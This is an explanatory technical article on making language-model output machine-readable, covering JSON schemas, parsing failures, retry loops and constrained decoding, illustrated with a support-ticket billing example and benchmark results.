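# Exact Output Formats for Programs That Call Language Models: Schemas, Length Limits and Enforced Compliance

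## What a program needs from a language model's output

An exact output format is a set of rules for the text a language model returns, strict enough that another program can read that text without human help. A language model is software that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT show the model's replies to a person, but companies also build models into software that sends the replies to a database, a payment system or a file. The receiving program follows fixed rules to find certain fields in certain places, and it has no fallback when they are missing.

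Suppose a company uses a language model to sort its support mail. For each customer message, or ticket, the model must return a category from a fixed list, a refund amount as a number, and a summary of at most 160 characters. A billing program reads the result and pays the refund. One ticket reads: "Hi, you charged me twice for March, $24.99 each time. Could I have one of them back? Dana." A person could answer this ticket in many acceptable ways, but the billing program can use only a narrow range of them.

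### How a model produces a reply

A model writes in tokens, units of text that are often fragments of words. Chenail-Larcher, Mahmoudi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Code Smells*, a catalogue of common faults in software that calls language models, describe tokens as the basic units of a model's input and output, and the model generates one at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model draws one token from that distribution and appends it to the text, and the cycle repeats. The probability of a whole reply is therefore a product:

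P(reply) = P(token 1 | prompt) × P(token 2 | prompt, token 1) × P(token 3 | prompt, tokens 1–2) × …

Suppose that for Dana's ticket the first token is an opening curly brace with probability 97%, the word "Here" with 2%, and something else with 1%. About two replies in a hundred will then open with "Here", and the tokens that follow will probably complete a sentence like "Here is the classification you asked for:". Ordinary sampling doesn't prevent this. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains that an unconstrained model can select any token at any step, including a curly brace where one would make the output invalid.

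Developers can make the model's choices more predictable by lowering a setting called temperature (T), which raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 0.3, the 2% chance of "Here" drops to between two and three in a million. Chenail-Larcher and colleagues recommend values from 0 to 0.3 for precise, repeatable automation, but note that some OpenAI reasoning models no longer offer the setting. A low temperature only strengthens whatever preference the model already has. If the model gives "Here" a 55% chance and the brace 45% on an unusual ticket, T = 0.3 raises the chance of the wrong opening to about 66%, and T = 0 produces it nearly every time.

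The company's software reaches the model through an API (application programming interface), a set of request formats that the provider's servers accept over the internet. An API call names a model, includes the developer's instructions and the text of the ticket, and may add settings such as temperature. The response is a structured record. In a sample that OpenAI publishes, the record contains an identifier, the model's name, the message, a count of the tokens used, and a `finish_reason` field that shows why generation stopped. Ordinary server code writes this record, so its format is dependable, but the model generates the text of the message, a string that may not follow the format the program needs.

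### JSON and the parser

A common format for the inner string is JSON (JavaScript Object Notation), a text format of named fields, lists, strings, numbers and true/false values. A correct output for Dana's ticket looks like this:

```json
{
  "category": "billing",
  "refund_amount": 24.99,
  "summary": "Customer paid twice for the March subscription and wants the second payment of $24.99 back."
}
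```

*The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format* (Bray, 2017), the internet standard for JSON, sets only a few rules. Curly brackets enclose an object, a colon separates each name from its value, and a comma separates one pair from the next. Names and strings go in quotation marks. A number consists of decimal digits, with an optional minus sign, fraction and exponent, so it cannot include a currency sign.

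A parser is the code that turns such text into data a program can work with. It checks the text against the grammar, starting at the first character. If the model writes "Sure! Here is the classification:" before the object, a human reader can skip the greeting. A strict parser reports an error at the first character and stops, because no JSON value can begin with a capital S. The billing program then never receives the object, even if the object itself is valid.

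The two standards documents for JSON differ slightly on how strict a parser must be. Under TC39's *The JSON Data Interchange Syntax*, from the committee behind the JavaScript standard, a conforming processor should not accept anything outside the grammar. Bray requires parsers to accept all valid JSON but lets them accept other forms too. Developers have used that latitude, and many write their own code to find the first brace and discard the rest. *A Layered Architecture for Developing and Enhancing Capabilities* (2024) describes how LangChain, a widely used framework for building applications on language models, first added several parsers for structured replies. These could not guarantee a structured reply even with carefully written prompts. LangChain later added others that retry or repair when parsing fails.

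### What a schema adds

Valid JSON can still be useless to the billing program. An object with the fields "type", "money" and "notes" parses correctly even if the program expects other field names. TC39 notes that JSON supplies only syntax, and that the two sides of an exchange must agree separately on what the parts mean.

A schema writes down a good part of that agreement in a form software can check. It describes the fields, types and allowed values that an output must have, usually in the language that the JSON Schema project maintains. For the support tickets it could look like this:

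```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "category": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["billing", "shipping", "technical", "account", "other"]
    },
    "refund_amount": { "type": "number" },
    "summary": { "type": "string", "maxLength": 160 }
  },
  "required": ["category", "refund_amount", "summary"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

The `enum` line lists the five valid categories, `required` makes all three fields compulsory, and `additionalProperties: false` forbids any others. `maxLength` caps the summary at 160 characters. It restricts only strings, according to documentation on Mintlify, so a summary that arrived as a number would pass `maxLength` but fail on `type`. A validator is software that compares an output with a schema. If the data does not conform, the Python validator in the JSON Schema project's introduction raises an exception, which halts the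 program unless other code handles it.

### Four separate requirements

The billing program has four requirements for each reply, and a reply can fail any one of them even when the rest of its content is fine.

| Requirement | What it means for the ticket | A reply that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| Valid syntax | The text follows the JSON grammar | `"refund_amount": $24.99` |
| Schema compliance | It also has the right fields, types and allowed values | `"refund_amount": "$24.99"` |
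| Length | The summary has 160 characters or fewer | A good summary of 210 characters |
| Nothing outside the requested content | The reply holds the object and no more | "Sure! Here is the classification:" and then the object |

The first two rows differ by a pair of quotation marks. Without them, the dollar sign is a syntax error and none of the reply can be parsed. Adding them makes the reply parse, but the billing program then receives text where it needs a number.

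The schema also sets the length limit, so length is strictly part of schema compliance. It has its own row because the limit is in characters but a model generates tokens, and a token can stand for one character or ten. The fourth requirement also covers errors that a parser can't detect. For example, a summary field that begins "Sure, here is a short summary:" is valid JSON and fits the schema, so those words end up in the customer's billing record.

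A survey in *We Need Structured Output* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives some idea of how often developers need each of these. In autumn 2023, 51 professionals at one large technology company described 134 cases where a constraint on model output would help. They needed a standard or custom format such as markdown or HTML in 26.1% of the cases, a choice from a fixed list in 23.9%, valid JSON with a particular schema in 16.4%, and a target length in 16.4%, with some cases in more than one group. Most respondents wanted the formats and fixed lists met exactly but would accept an approximate length. An approximate length isn't enough when the system receiving the text enforces a limit. One respondent, for example, needed titles of at most 100 characters because YouTube's short-video service accepts no more.

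The same respondents complained that models add text they didn't ask for. Someone sorting film reviews, for example, wants only "Positive" but also gets a clause explaining why, which can cause errors in the code that reads the label. Liu and colleagues suggest this happens because developers often train general-purpose models to be conversational and give rich detail, which doesn't suit a program that needs one word.

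Published software also has these mismatches. *Are LLMs Correctly Integrated into Software Systems?* (Shao, Huang and colleagues, 2024) examined the May 2024 versions of 100 open-source applications that combine a language model with document search. In 26 of them, the model's output did not reliably match the format the rest of the program required, which could stop the program or make it behave incorrectly. In 36, the model produced unnecessary output, which mostly slowed execution and used extra tokens.

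### Where programs read the output

Data extraction is the simplest use. In an example from OpenAI's announcement, a model turns meeting notes into a list of action items, each with a description, a due date and an owner. The sample schema allows the date or the owner to be null, JSON's marker for an absent value, so the model can still produce valid output when the notes don't give one. The support-ticket classifier also extracts data, but its output is tied to a payment.

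Exact formats matter even more for agents, because agents call models many times in a row. An agent is a system in which a model works through a task in steps, choosing a tool at each step (a search, a database query, a payment) and writing the arguments for it. In another of OpenAI's examples, a user asks for last May's orders that the shop fulfilled but delivered late. The model has to translate this into a query with a table name, a list of columns, a set of conditions and a sort order, and the database must recognise every column name. In a survey of the field, *Small Language Models for Agentic Systems*, Sharma and Mehta (2025) argue that following the format often matters more in agent systems than the quality of the prose. Their judgement is hard to dispute for database queries, because these contain no prose.

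Generated code goes straight into a file, so if the reply opens with "Here is the updated function", that sentence becomes the first line of the program and the compiler or interpreter rejects it. Unrequested changes are harder to catch when they are valid code. One respondent to Liu and colleagues wanted a model only to add debugging print statements to a method, but the model frequently changed other syntax too.

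### Why "almost always" is too little

A person using a chat assistant would hardly notice if one reply in a hundred had the wrong layout, but in a chain of calls these errors compound. If each step independently complies with probability p, all n steps comply with probability pⁿ. At 99% per step, every step of a 20-step agent run complies about 82% of the time (0.99²⁰).

| Compliance per call | 20 steps all right | 100 steps all right | Failures per million calls |
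|---|---|---|---|
| 93% | 23% | 0.07% | 70,000 |
| 99% | 82% | 37% | 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 90% | 1,000 |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 99% | 100 |

The 93% in the first row comes from OpenAI, which reported in August 2024 that a new version of GPT-4o, trained on complicated schemas, achieved that score on the company's own benchmark of schema compliance. An older model, gpt-4-0613, scored under 40%. OpenAI judged 93% too low for dependable applications and added enforcement during generation, which raised the score to 100%. These models are old now, but the right-hand column applies to any model. A company that handles a million tickets a day at 99.9% compliance gets 1,000 replies a day that its billing program cannot use.

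The multiplication assumes that steps fail independently and that one bad step ruins the run. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) starts from the same arithmetic, by which a system with a 1% error rate per step should be expected to fail after about 100 steps. It then describes how a small model, gpt-4.1-mini, completed a puzzle of more than a million moves without a mistake. The system asked for each move several times, discarded replies that were too long or wrongly formatted, and continued until one answer led the others by three votes. A program can therefore tolerate a high failure rate per call if it detects the failures and makes more calls. With perfect detection and independent failures, a single retry would cut a 1% failure rate to 0.01% and raise the 20-step run's chance of success from 82% to 99.8%.

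Independence is the weaker of the two assumptions. Meyerson and colleagues counted the steps where the first two answers were both wrong. Independence predicted one or two in the whole run, but they found many more when long replies were allowed, especially when a lenient parser repaired bad formatting instead of rejecting it. Some inputs are harder than others, and a second attempt at the same difficult ticket may go wrong like the first. In preliminary experiments, they also observed that a wrongly formatted answer was more likely to come from a model that had already made a mistake, which is a reason for caution about code that repairs the brackets and then pays the refund.

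Recent models make fewer of these errors, and on some tasks none that a test could find. In *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026), models had to list the equations that justify each step of a proof, or return an empty list if none did, and no model made a formatting error. That format is simpler than most schemas, though, and a test with no failures gives only a loose upper bound on the true failure rate. A model that fails once in a thousand calls still has about a 5% chance of getting through 3,000 test tickets without a failure (0.999³⁰⁰⁰). To rule out that failure rate with reasonable confidence, the company would need to test the model on at least 3,000 tickets similar to those its customers will send, and see no failures.

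## How departures from the format break the receiving program

Dana's ticket gives a model few openings to be helpful. Another customer's ticket gives it more: "Both my deliveries came late. Please refund the delivery fees, $18 each, so $40 in total. Sam." The developer's instructions tell the model to copy the amount the customer asks for and to return only the JSON object, so the billing program should receive this:

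```json
{
  "category": "shipping",
  "refund_amount": 40,
  "summary": "Both deliveries arrived late and the customer wants the delivery fees back, $40 in total."
}
```

But two fees of $18 make $36, and "shipping" only roughly describes a late delivery. A person answering Sam would mention the sum, and would probably start with a friendly sentence or an apology. If a model does the same, the billing program can't use the output or will misread it.

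### Text outside the object

The most familiar departure is an opening sentence such as "Sure! Here is the classification:", which in a chat introduces the block below it. A strict parser fails at the first letter of that sentence.

Training probably encourages these openings. Developers usually refine a language model using people's judgements of its replies. People can't rate millions of replies, so a second model, the reward model, learns from a sample of their choices and scores the rest. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists length, bold text and exclamation marks (as in "Sure!") among the surface features that can raise a reward model's scores.

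A code fence is nearly as common. Markdown, a plain-text notation that chat interfaces turn into headings, bold type and boxes, marks code with three backticks on the line before and three on the line after. A chat interface shows Sam's object in a box, but the parser gets a backtick as its first character and reports an error, as it does with a greeting.

The evidence is better for markdown than for greetings. OpenAI's Model Spec (2024), which describes how the company's models should behave, had a default setting named "interactive" that called for markdown and a chatty style. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), a standard reward model favoured bold answers 89.0% of the time and answers with lists 92.5% of the time, where an unbiased one would score about 50%. The researchers had deliberately built that bias into the training data,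 so the figures show how readily a reward model learns a formatting bias but are little evidence of how strong the bias is in commercial systems. In *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct used substantially more headings, bold text and list items after training with an English-language reward model. None of these results concerns code fences directly, but the same bias could easily produce them.

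The model may also respond to Sam's wrong total with a clarifying question, such as "The two fees come to $36, but you wrote $40. Which amount should I refund?" This could be the best reply for a human reader, but the billing program can't answer it and Sam never sees it. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* lists asking clarifying questions when necessary as a default behaviour. The same list includes supporting the different needs of chat and programmatic use, so OpenAI had seen the conflict, but the model still has to tell from the prompt whether a person or a program will read its reply.

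An apology in prose, such as "I'm sorry about the late deliveries, Sam, but I can't issue refunds myself," also fails to parse. The model has answered the ticket instead of classifying it. A polite support agent might well write that sentence, though the evidence that training encourages apologies is weaker than the evidence that it encourages markdown.

### Changes inside the object

Other departures leave the JSON intact. One reply can contain several of them:

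```json
{
  "category": "late_delivery",
  "refund": "$36",
  "summary": "Both deliveries arrived late and the customer wants the fees back.",
  "note": "The two fees add up to $36, not $40."
}
```

A human reader would probably prefer this output to the correct one. It parses, but a validator rejects it because the category isn't on the list, `refund_amount` is missing, and the schema allows neither `refund` nor `note`.

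The added field, `note`, holds what a human reviewer would most like to know. A program without a validator reads only the fields it was written for, so it never reads the note. The link to training is indirect. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) reports that preference models, which include reward models, often favour longer replies even when the extra length adds no real information.

A renamed field is probably a different sort of error. A person would take `refund` and `refund_amount` to mean the same thing, but the program looks up the exact name. Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner (2026), in *LLMStructBench*, counted outputs that lacked a required field when only the prompt asked for the format. This fault appeared in 36.8% of the flawed but readable outputs from the smallest DeepSeek-R1 model, which has 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), and in at most 1.2%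 of those from the versions with 7 billion or more. Lost field names therefore look more like a weakness of small models than an excess of helpfulness.

The text `"$40"` in place of the number `40` tells a human the currency. Ordinary writing nearly always puts a currency sign on a price, which may be enough to explain why a model does so, without chat training as a cause. Tenckhoff and colleagues distinguish coercible mismatches from type errors. The text `"42"` in place of the number `42` is a coercible mismatch, and their scoring gives it partial credit because simple conversion recovers the value. `"$40"` would be a type error and earn no credit.

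The program has a queue for each of its five categories but none for the invented category, `late_delivery`. That label would be useful in a chat because it is more precise than `shipping`. Roig (2025) reviewed 900 recorded agent runs in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* and similarly found that models facing uncertainty often replaced a missing item with a plausible alternative, which he calls over-helpfulness. In a separate set of database tasks, one model filtered on the region code "SW" without checking which codes the table used. The query ran, matched nothing, and returned a zero that the model accepted as the answer.

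The last kind of departure is the unrequested correction. Suppose the model gets every field name and type right but changes the refund to 36. In a chat it would explain the change, and Sam could object. A number field has no room for an explanation, so the program pays $36 and no check reports an error. The model should have returned the requested figure, whether or not it should also have raised the discrepancy in some permitted way.

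### Loud and silent failures

A loud failure stops the program or raises a visible error. In a silent failure, the program continues with wrong or missing data. The same reply can cause either, depending on how the developer wrote the code that reads it.

| The model's output | Code that fails loudly | Code that fails silently |
|---|---|---|
| `"refund": 40` | `ticket["refund_amount"]` in Python raises an error | `ticket.get("refund_amount", 0)` returns 0 |
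| `"refund_amount": "$40"` | `float("$40")` in Python raises an error | `(float)"$40"` in PHP gives 0 |
| `"refund_amount": "1,200.00"` | `float("1,200.00")` in Python raises an error | `parseFloat("1,200.00")` in JavaScript gives 1 |
| `"category": "late_delivery"` | A check against the five allowed values rejects it | A final "else" branch files it under "other" |

The code in the right-hand column is reasonable by ordinary standards, because defaults and lenient conversions keep one odd record from crashing a whole batch. But when the input comes from a language model, they can turn a $1,200 refund into a $1 refund.

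Suppose one reply in 1,000 renames the refund field and the company handles 10,000 tickets a day. If the code raises an error, ten tickets a day go to an error log, and the company can run them again or give them to a person. If the code fills in a zero instead, ten customers a day get no refund and the database marks their tickets as settled. If the first complaint takes three weeks to reach a developer, there will be 210 such tickets among 210,000 records. Their records look the same as those of customers who never asked for a refund, so to find them the company has to reread the original messages, if it kept them.

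Tenckhoff and colleagues made a similar judgement in their scoring. They gave values three times the weight of field names because a wrong value can silently corrupt later steps, while a missing or extra field is often less severe. That holds when the reading code detects the missing field, but if the code fills in a default of zero, the missing field becomes a wrong value.

The software behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026), an experiment in which models choose between options, makes up to ten attempts to get a readable answer. If they all fail, it can record the choice "GREEN" by default, with an error message in the field for the model's reasoning. Anyone who tallied only the choices would count the failure as a real decision. The study's main model never triggered this default, so the published results don't depend on it, but a weaker model could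 trigger it if another team reused the code.

In an agent, a silent error also affects later steps. *Do Tool Calls Execute as Intended?* (2026) examines tool calls that surrounding software alters before they reach the tool. Later calls use the result of the altered call, so the agent can reach a wrong answer even if every later call arrives exactly as the model wrote it.

### Documented failures in agent runs

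*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (2026) records a failure that produced an error at first and later became silent. A coding agent used gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model that anyone can download. This model writes special markers into each tool call to separate the tool's name from the rest of the message, and the server program, vLLM, has to parse them. In the recorded run, a stray marker and the word after it stayed attached to the name `file_read`, and the agent's software rejected the call because the tool name was invalid.

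The model could not see the stray marker, and its next message treated the failure as its own mistake. It tried again but put the call in the message's reasoning section, and the software dropped the call without reporting an error. The model then started a search, still without the lines of code it had tried to read.

The same agent produced no such errors with a corrected build of vLLM, so the fault was in the server. Catching the errors and retrying the calls also worked, and raised the share of tasks solved at the first attempt from 42% to 64.64%. Before that fix, formatting errors had made the agent fail about a third of the tasks the model could solve.

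Roig documents a fault in the model's own output. Granite 4 Small, an IBM model, successfully created a directory and two empty files in 29 of 30 runs. In the remaining run, it left the final closing brace off its tool call. The software returned an error message saying that it had found no valid call and that the JSON needed better formatting. The model made 19 attempts to recover, some repeating the call unchanged and others adding needless escape characters. Halfway through, it switched to a different tool and left off the same brace. The run ended when it reached its limit of 20 rounds.

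In another of Roig's runs, visible errors led to a wrong answer in a valid format. The same model had to compute a sales total from data files, but the Python code it wrote kept failing on badly escaped line breaks. It ran a one-line test program, which worked, then stopped using Python and wrote a results file containing the total 191.34. That is the sum of 123.45 and 67.89, two figures that appear in the failed code and look very much like placeholders. The results file was well-formed JSON, and only a comparison with the benchmark's known answer could reveal the error.

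### How often prompting alone fails

LLMStructBench measures prompt-only formatting most directly. Tenckhoff and colleagues had GPT-4o generate test messages, then reviewed them by hand and kept 995, in five groups of 199. One group consists of IT support tickets with five fields to extract. They tested 22 open models, with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters, and GPT-4o for reference. Each model processed every message under five set-ups, which differed in whether the prompt contained the schema and an example, and in what the server enforced.

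| Schema and example in the prompt | Setting on the server | Failed runs | Share of 21,890 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 1,597 | 7.3% |
| No | Any JSON | 726 | 3.3% |
| Yes | Any JSON | 445 | 2.0% |
| No | The schema | 135 | 0.6% |
| Yes | The schema | 18 | 0.08% |

The percentages are the published counts divided by 22 models times 995 messages. A run counts as failed only if it returned no usable object. The test code also extracted objects from longer replies where it could, so a strict parser would have rejected more than 7.3% of the prompt-only replies.

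That average doesn't describe a typical model, because Microsoft's Phi-3 family did very poorly with the prompt-only set-up and accounted for much of the total. The prompt-only set-up still gave 11 of the 22 models their best overall score, which also counted the content of the fields. About 35% of runs produced a fully correct object under both the first set-up and the last, so enforcement removed the failures without increasing the number of correct answers.

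*StructEval* (Jiang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 2,035 tasks in 18 formats, including JSON, web pages and diagrams. The prompt forbade explanations, comments and code fences, and required a fixed marker before and after the output. For text formats, 20% of the score depends on whether the output parses and 80% on whether it contains the required fields and values, so the score isn't a compliance rate. GPT-4o scored highest, averaging 76.02 out of 100, and Phi-3-mini scored lowest, averaging 40.79.

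Scores within these averages varied widely by format. Most models scored above 90 when generating common formats such as JSON. On TOML, a format for configuration files, the commercial models averaged about 76 and the open ones under 9. Phi-3-mini lost some points because it frequently put an extra vertical bar before the closing marker when converting TOML files.

Most of these models are now old, and newer results for JSON are better. In *LatentMD* (2026), every model produced JSON that parsed in every test, even with five or more levels of nesting. The same models had mixed results on Python text blocks, which open and close with identical triple quotes, whereas JSON's opening and closing braces differ. JSON that parses must also match the schema. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) included the schema in the input and checked the output against it.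 GPT-5.4 passed 99.3% of the time and Gemini 3 Flash Preview 93.9%, in averages weighted toward harder schemas. A company that relies on the prompt alone should still plan for a failure rate between one in 200 and one in 15.

### Validation, repair and retry

The usual defence is a retry loop. The code parses each reply, checks it against the schema, and passes it on only if both steps succeed. Otherwise it repairs the reply or calls the model again, up to a fixed limit. The code must finish these checks before the program acts on any part of the reply. If the program has already sent a payment, for example, a retry may send it again.

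Ordinary code can repair malformed output with little computation. The program behind *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* trims any text outside the outermost braces, removes control characters, and tries to supply missing braces. Trimming removes greetings and code fences, but it can also remove useful information. If the model wrote "Note that the fees add up to $36, so I used that figure" above the object, trimming leaves a valid object with 36 in it and no warning.

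A second call costs more but can include an explanation of what went wrong. *FlowMind* (2026), a system that turns a model's reasoning into workflows, has one recovery prompt for replies that don't parse and another for failed function calls. The second prompt includes the arguments the model used, the error message and the correct form of the call. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) checks each call for missing fields, wrong types and values outside the allowed list before the tool runs. It limits the number of repairs in each run and asks the model for a new version only when earlier fixes have failed. Unless the prompt changes, a retry at temperature 0 will mostly reproduce the failed reply.

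The arithmetic of retries looks very favourable at first. Let p be the probability that one call complies, and suppose each attempt is independent of the last. The expected number of calls, E, is one call plus, with probability 1 − p, the whole process again:

E = 1 + (1 − p) × E, so E = 1/p

At p = 0.93, that comes to 1.08 calls per ticket. All three calls fail with probability 0.07³, or about 343 tickets in a million. With 8% more calls, the company seems to have nearly eliminated the problem.

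The estimate is wrong when some tickets are harder than others. Sam's ticket, for example, will still contain a wrong sum at the second attempt. The table compares three cases, all with 93% compliance on the first call and a limit of three calls.

| How the failures are spread | All three calls fail | Per million tickets | Average calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every ticket complies 93% of the time | 0.034% | 343 | 1.07 |
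| 5% of tickets comply 20% of the time, the rest about 97% | 2.6% | 25,600 | 1.10 |
| 7% of tickets never comply, the rest always do | 7% | 70,000 | 1.14 |

The middle case leaves about 75 times as many failures as the first. If ticket i complies with probability pᵢ, the chance of three failures is the average of (1 − pᵢ)³ over all tickets. That average is never smaller than the cube of the average failure rate, so the estimate that assumes independent failures is a best case. The average number of calls is nearly the same in all three rows, so a company that tracks only its spending on model calls won't notice the extra failures.

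In a small test, some format failures recurred when the call was retried. Shapiro, Al-Khatib and colleagues (2026), in *Schema-Validated LLM Workflows*, ran gpt-4o-mini on 25 business tasks through each of six set-ups, with and without retries. Two of the software libraries, DSPy and Agno, produced valid output for 80% of the tasks, and a third, CrewAI, for 60%. Retries left all three rates unchanged but raised the average number of calls per task from 1.0 to 1.6 for DSPy and Agno and to 2.2 for CrewAI. Those averages are what four failed calls on every failing task would produce. If each attempt had an independent 80% chance of success, four failures in a row would occur in about one in 600 tasks, but with DSPy and Agno they occurred in five out of 25.

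The model was probably not at fault, since it reached 100% through the other three set-ups, and retrying the request can't fix the code that connects the model. But the sample is tiny. In the main experiment, with 5,400 runs, the set-up without a framework fell from 100% to 38.8% on the same model, so it is hard to read those rates as measuring anything but the test's own software.

Granite's missing brace also recurred, even though the model had caused the error and the error message identified the problem. On a task that required reading two lines from a file, Roig found that the model recovered from a rejected tool call in two runs and failed to recover in six.

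A retry can also hide the reason for the first failure. Suppose the model's first reply is a question about whether to refund $36 or $40, and the program retries with an instruction to return only a valid JSON object. The second reply will probably be valid JSON containing one of the two amounts, and the billing program will pay it without raising an error, even though the question was never answered.

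After the last attempt, the code should fail closed, which means rejecting the output and sending the ticket to a person instead of filling in a default. Developers can set the retry limit by comparing how often first and second attempts succeed in their own logs. The two rates would match if failures were independent, but in the middle row of the table, 93% of first attempts succeed and only 53% of second attempts do. A gap that wide means the remaining tickets need a different prompt, a code fix or a person's attention, and a fourth or fifth identical call will mostly add to the bill.

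## How constrained decoding rules out invalid tokens

At each step of generation, constrained decoding blocks every token that would make the output invalid, whereas a retry loop catches a malformed reply only after the model has written it. Software called a grammar engine works out which tokens to block. It runs next to the model on the server and leaves the model unchanged.

The effect on syntax can be large, at least for small models. In *XGrammar*, Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2024) had Llama-3.1 8B write function calls that had to fit a schema. Switching on the engine raised the share of correct calls from 62% to 100%, and the share of correct XML output from 80% to 100%. Without the engine, the model often added explanations or used the wrong type, the same faults that stop the billing program.

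### The blocking loop

The procedure has one preparatory step and a loop.

1. Before generation starts, the engine compiles the schema into a grammar, a set of rules that defines which strings are valid.
2. The engine works out the current position in the grammar from the text so far.
3. It finds every token that could come next and still leave some way to finish a valid output.
4. The model computes its usual probabilities, and the engine sets the probability of every other token to zero.
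5. The software rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one, draws a token and appends it to the text.
6. The loop returns to step 2. It ends when the software draws the token that closes the output, which the engine allows only once the object is complete.

Step 3 requires the engine to look ahead. For the category field, `ship` is a valid beginning because `shipping` is on the list. No category begins with `shop`, so the engine has to block that token even though the text would still be a valid JSON string.

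Write p(t | h) for the probability the model gives to token t after the prompt and text so far, h, and V(h) for the set of valid next tokens. The new probability q is then:

q(t | h) = p(t | h) / α(h) if t is in V(h), and 0 otherwise

α(h) = the sum of p(a | h) over every token a in V(h)

*The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (Reddy, Walker and colleagues, 2026) defines the feasible mass, α(h), as the share of the model's own probability that falls on valid tokens.

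After the model writes `"refund_amount":` for Sam's ticket, it has to produce a value. In this example, it divides its probability among four tokens.

| Next token | Model's probability | Valid? | Probability after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|
| `40` | 0.45 | Yes | 0.90 |
| `4` | 0.05 | Yes | 0.10 |
| A quotation mark | 0.35 | No | 0 |
| `null` | 0.15 | No | 0 |

The schema requires a number, so the engine blocks `null` and the quotation mark, which would probably have led to `"$40"`. The allowed tokens, `40` and `4`, have a combined probability, or feasible mass, of 0.45 + 0.05 = 0.50. Dividing by 0.50 doubles both probabilities, so `40` is still nine times as likely as `4`.

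If the software draws `4`, the next step allows another digit, a decimal point or the comma that ends the field. The model may still reach 40 by adding a zero, or it may write the comma and refund Sam $4. The grammar allows both because both are numbers.

The set of valid tokens changes as the model writes. In an example from OpenAI, an opening brace is valid at the start of an object with a field called `value`, but not after the model has written `{"val`. The engine therefore needs a new list after every token, covering the whole vocabulary, which is about 128,000 tokens for Llama 3.1. Much of the research on grammar engines is about producing that list quickly.

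### Finite-state machines

The simplest kind of grammar corresponds to a finite-state machine. The machine has a fixed set of states (Q), an alphabet of characters (Σ), a table (δ) that gives the next state for each combination of current state and character, a start state (q₀), and a set of accepting states (F), where the text may end. Programmers usually write such grammars as regular expressions, which are short patterns such as `[0-9]*`, which matches any number of digits.

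*Efficient Guided Generation for Large Language Models* (Willard and Louf, 2023), the paper behind the open-source library Outlines, illustrates the method with a pattern for decimal numbers and a vocabulary of five tokens: `A`, `.`, `42`, `.2` and `1`. At the start, the engine blocks `A`. If the model then writes `.2`, the number already has its decimal point, so only `42` and `1` remain valid. If it writes `1` instead, every token except `A` remains valid.

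A definition in *Automata-Based Steering of Large Language Models for Diverse Structured Generation* (2025) makes the look-ahead in step 3 exact. A state is live if some path leads from it to an accepting state, and dead if none does. The valid tokens in state q are those whose characters, read one after another, take the machine from q to a live state:

V(q) = { w in the vocabulary : δ*(q, w) is live }

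Here δ* is the transition table applied to each character of the token w in turn.

V(q) depends only on the state, and the number of states is fixed, so an engine can compute every V(q) before generation starts. Willard and Louf's main contribution was this precomputed index. Their program builds it by running each token through the machine from every state where it could begin and recording the states where it is valid. During generation, the engine looks up the current state, which takes the same time on average regardless of vocabulary size. They compared this method with a version of Guidance, a library from 2023, that matched the pattern against the output from its beginning at every step and tried all 50,257 tokens in GPT-2's vocabulary. That version's running time rose steeply as outputs got longer.

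One of their demonstrations also shows that a pattern can enforce an answer's format without making the answer correct. They asked a small GPT-2 model what year Noam Chomsky was born. Without constraints, it answered that Professor Chomsky was born in about 1895, near Paris. With a pattern that allowed only "19" and two more digits, it answered 1952, but Chomsky was born in 1928.

### Nested structures and context-free grammars

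The support-ticket schema is flat, with three fields and no lists, so a finite-state machine can represent it. But the company might also want the conversation behind each ticket, in which every message has a list of replies and every reply is itself a message. Brackets in the output could then be nested to any depth, and they must close in the right order. To keep track of them, a machine needs a different state for each number of open brackets, so a machine with a fixed number of states can handle nesting only up to a chosen depth.

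A context-free grammar has no such limit, because its rules can refer to one another and to themselves:

```
message = '{"text":' string ',"replies":[' replies ']}'
replies = nothing  |  list
list    = message  |  message ',' list
```

The vertical bar means "or". A message contains replies, replies can contain a list, and a list contains messages, so three lines describe conversations of any depth. OpenAI gives a similar example, a schema for web pages in which each element can contain further elements. It compiles every schema to a context-free grammar to support this kind of nesting.

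To follow such a grammar, an engine typically uses a pushdown automaton, which is a finite-state machine with a stack. When the engine enters one rule from inside another, it saves the return point on the stack. When the inner rule ends, the engine removes that return point and continues from there. At the fifth level of a conversation, the stack holds the return points needed to close all the levels above.

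The stack also prevents an engine from computing the valid tokens for every possible situation in advance, the step that made Willard and Louf's index so fast. The stack can grow without limit, so the number of possible situations is infinite.

### Tokens that cross grammar boundaries

Grammars divide text into meaningful units such as a string, a number or a comma. A model's tokens often cut across those units. After `40` in Sam's ticket, for example, the model may produce a single token made of a comma and a quotation mark. That token ends the number, separates the fields and opens the next field name, so to check it the engine has to leave the rule for numbers, return to the rule for objects and enter the rule for names.

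Willard and Louf describe the same difficulty in Python code. A model writing `def foo():` might produce `f` and then the token `oo(`, which completes the function's name and opens its list of arguments. An engine that treated `f` as the finished name would block a valid token. Dong and colleagues report a similar flaw in Outlines, whose parser for context-free grammars considered only the most recent unit and could misjudge tokens that spanned several. Tokens can also contain part of a character, since computers store many accented letters and emoji as several bytes, so the engine built by Dong and colleagues reads bytes.

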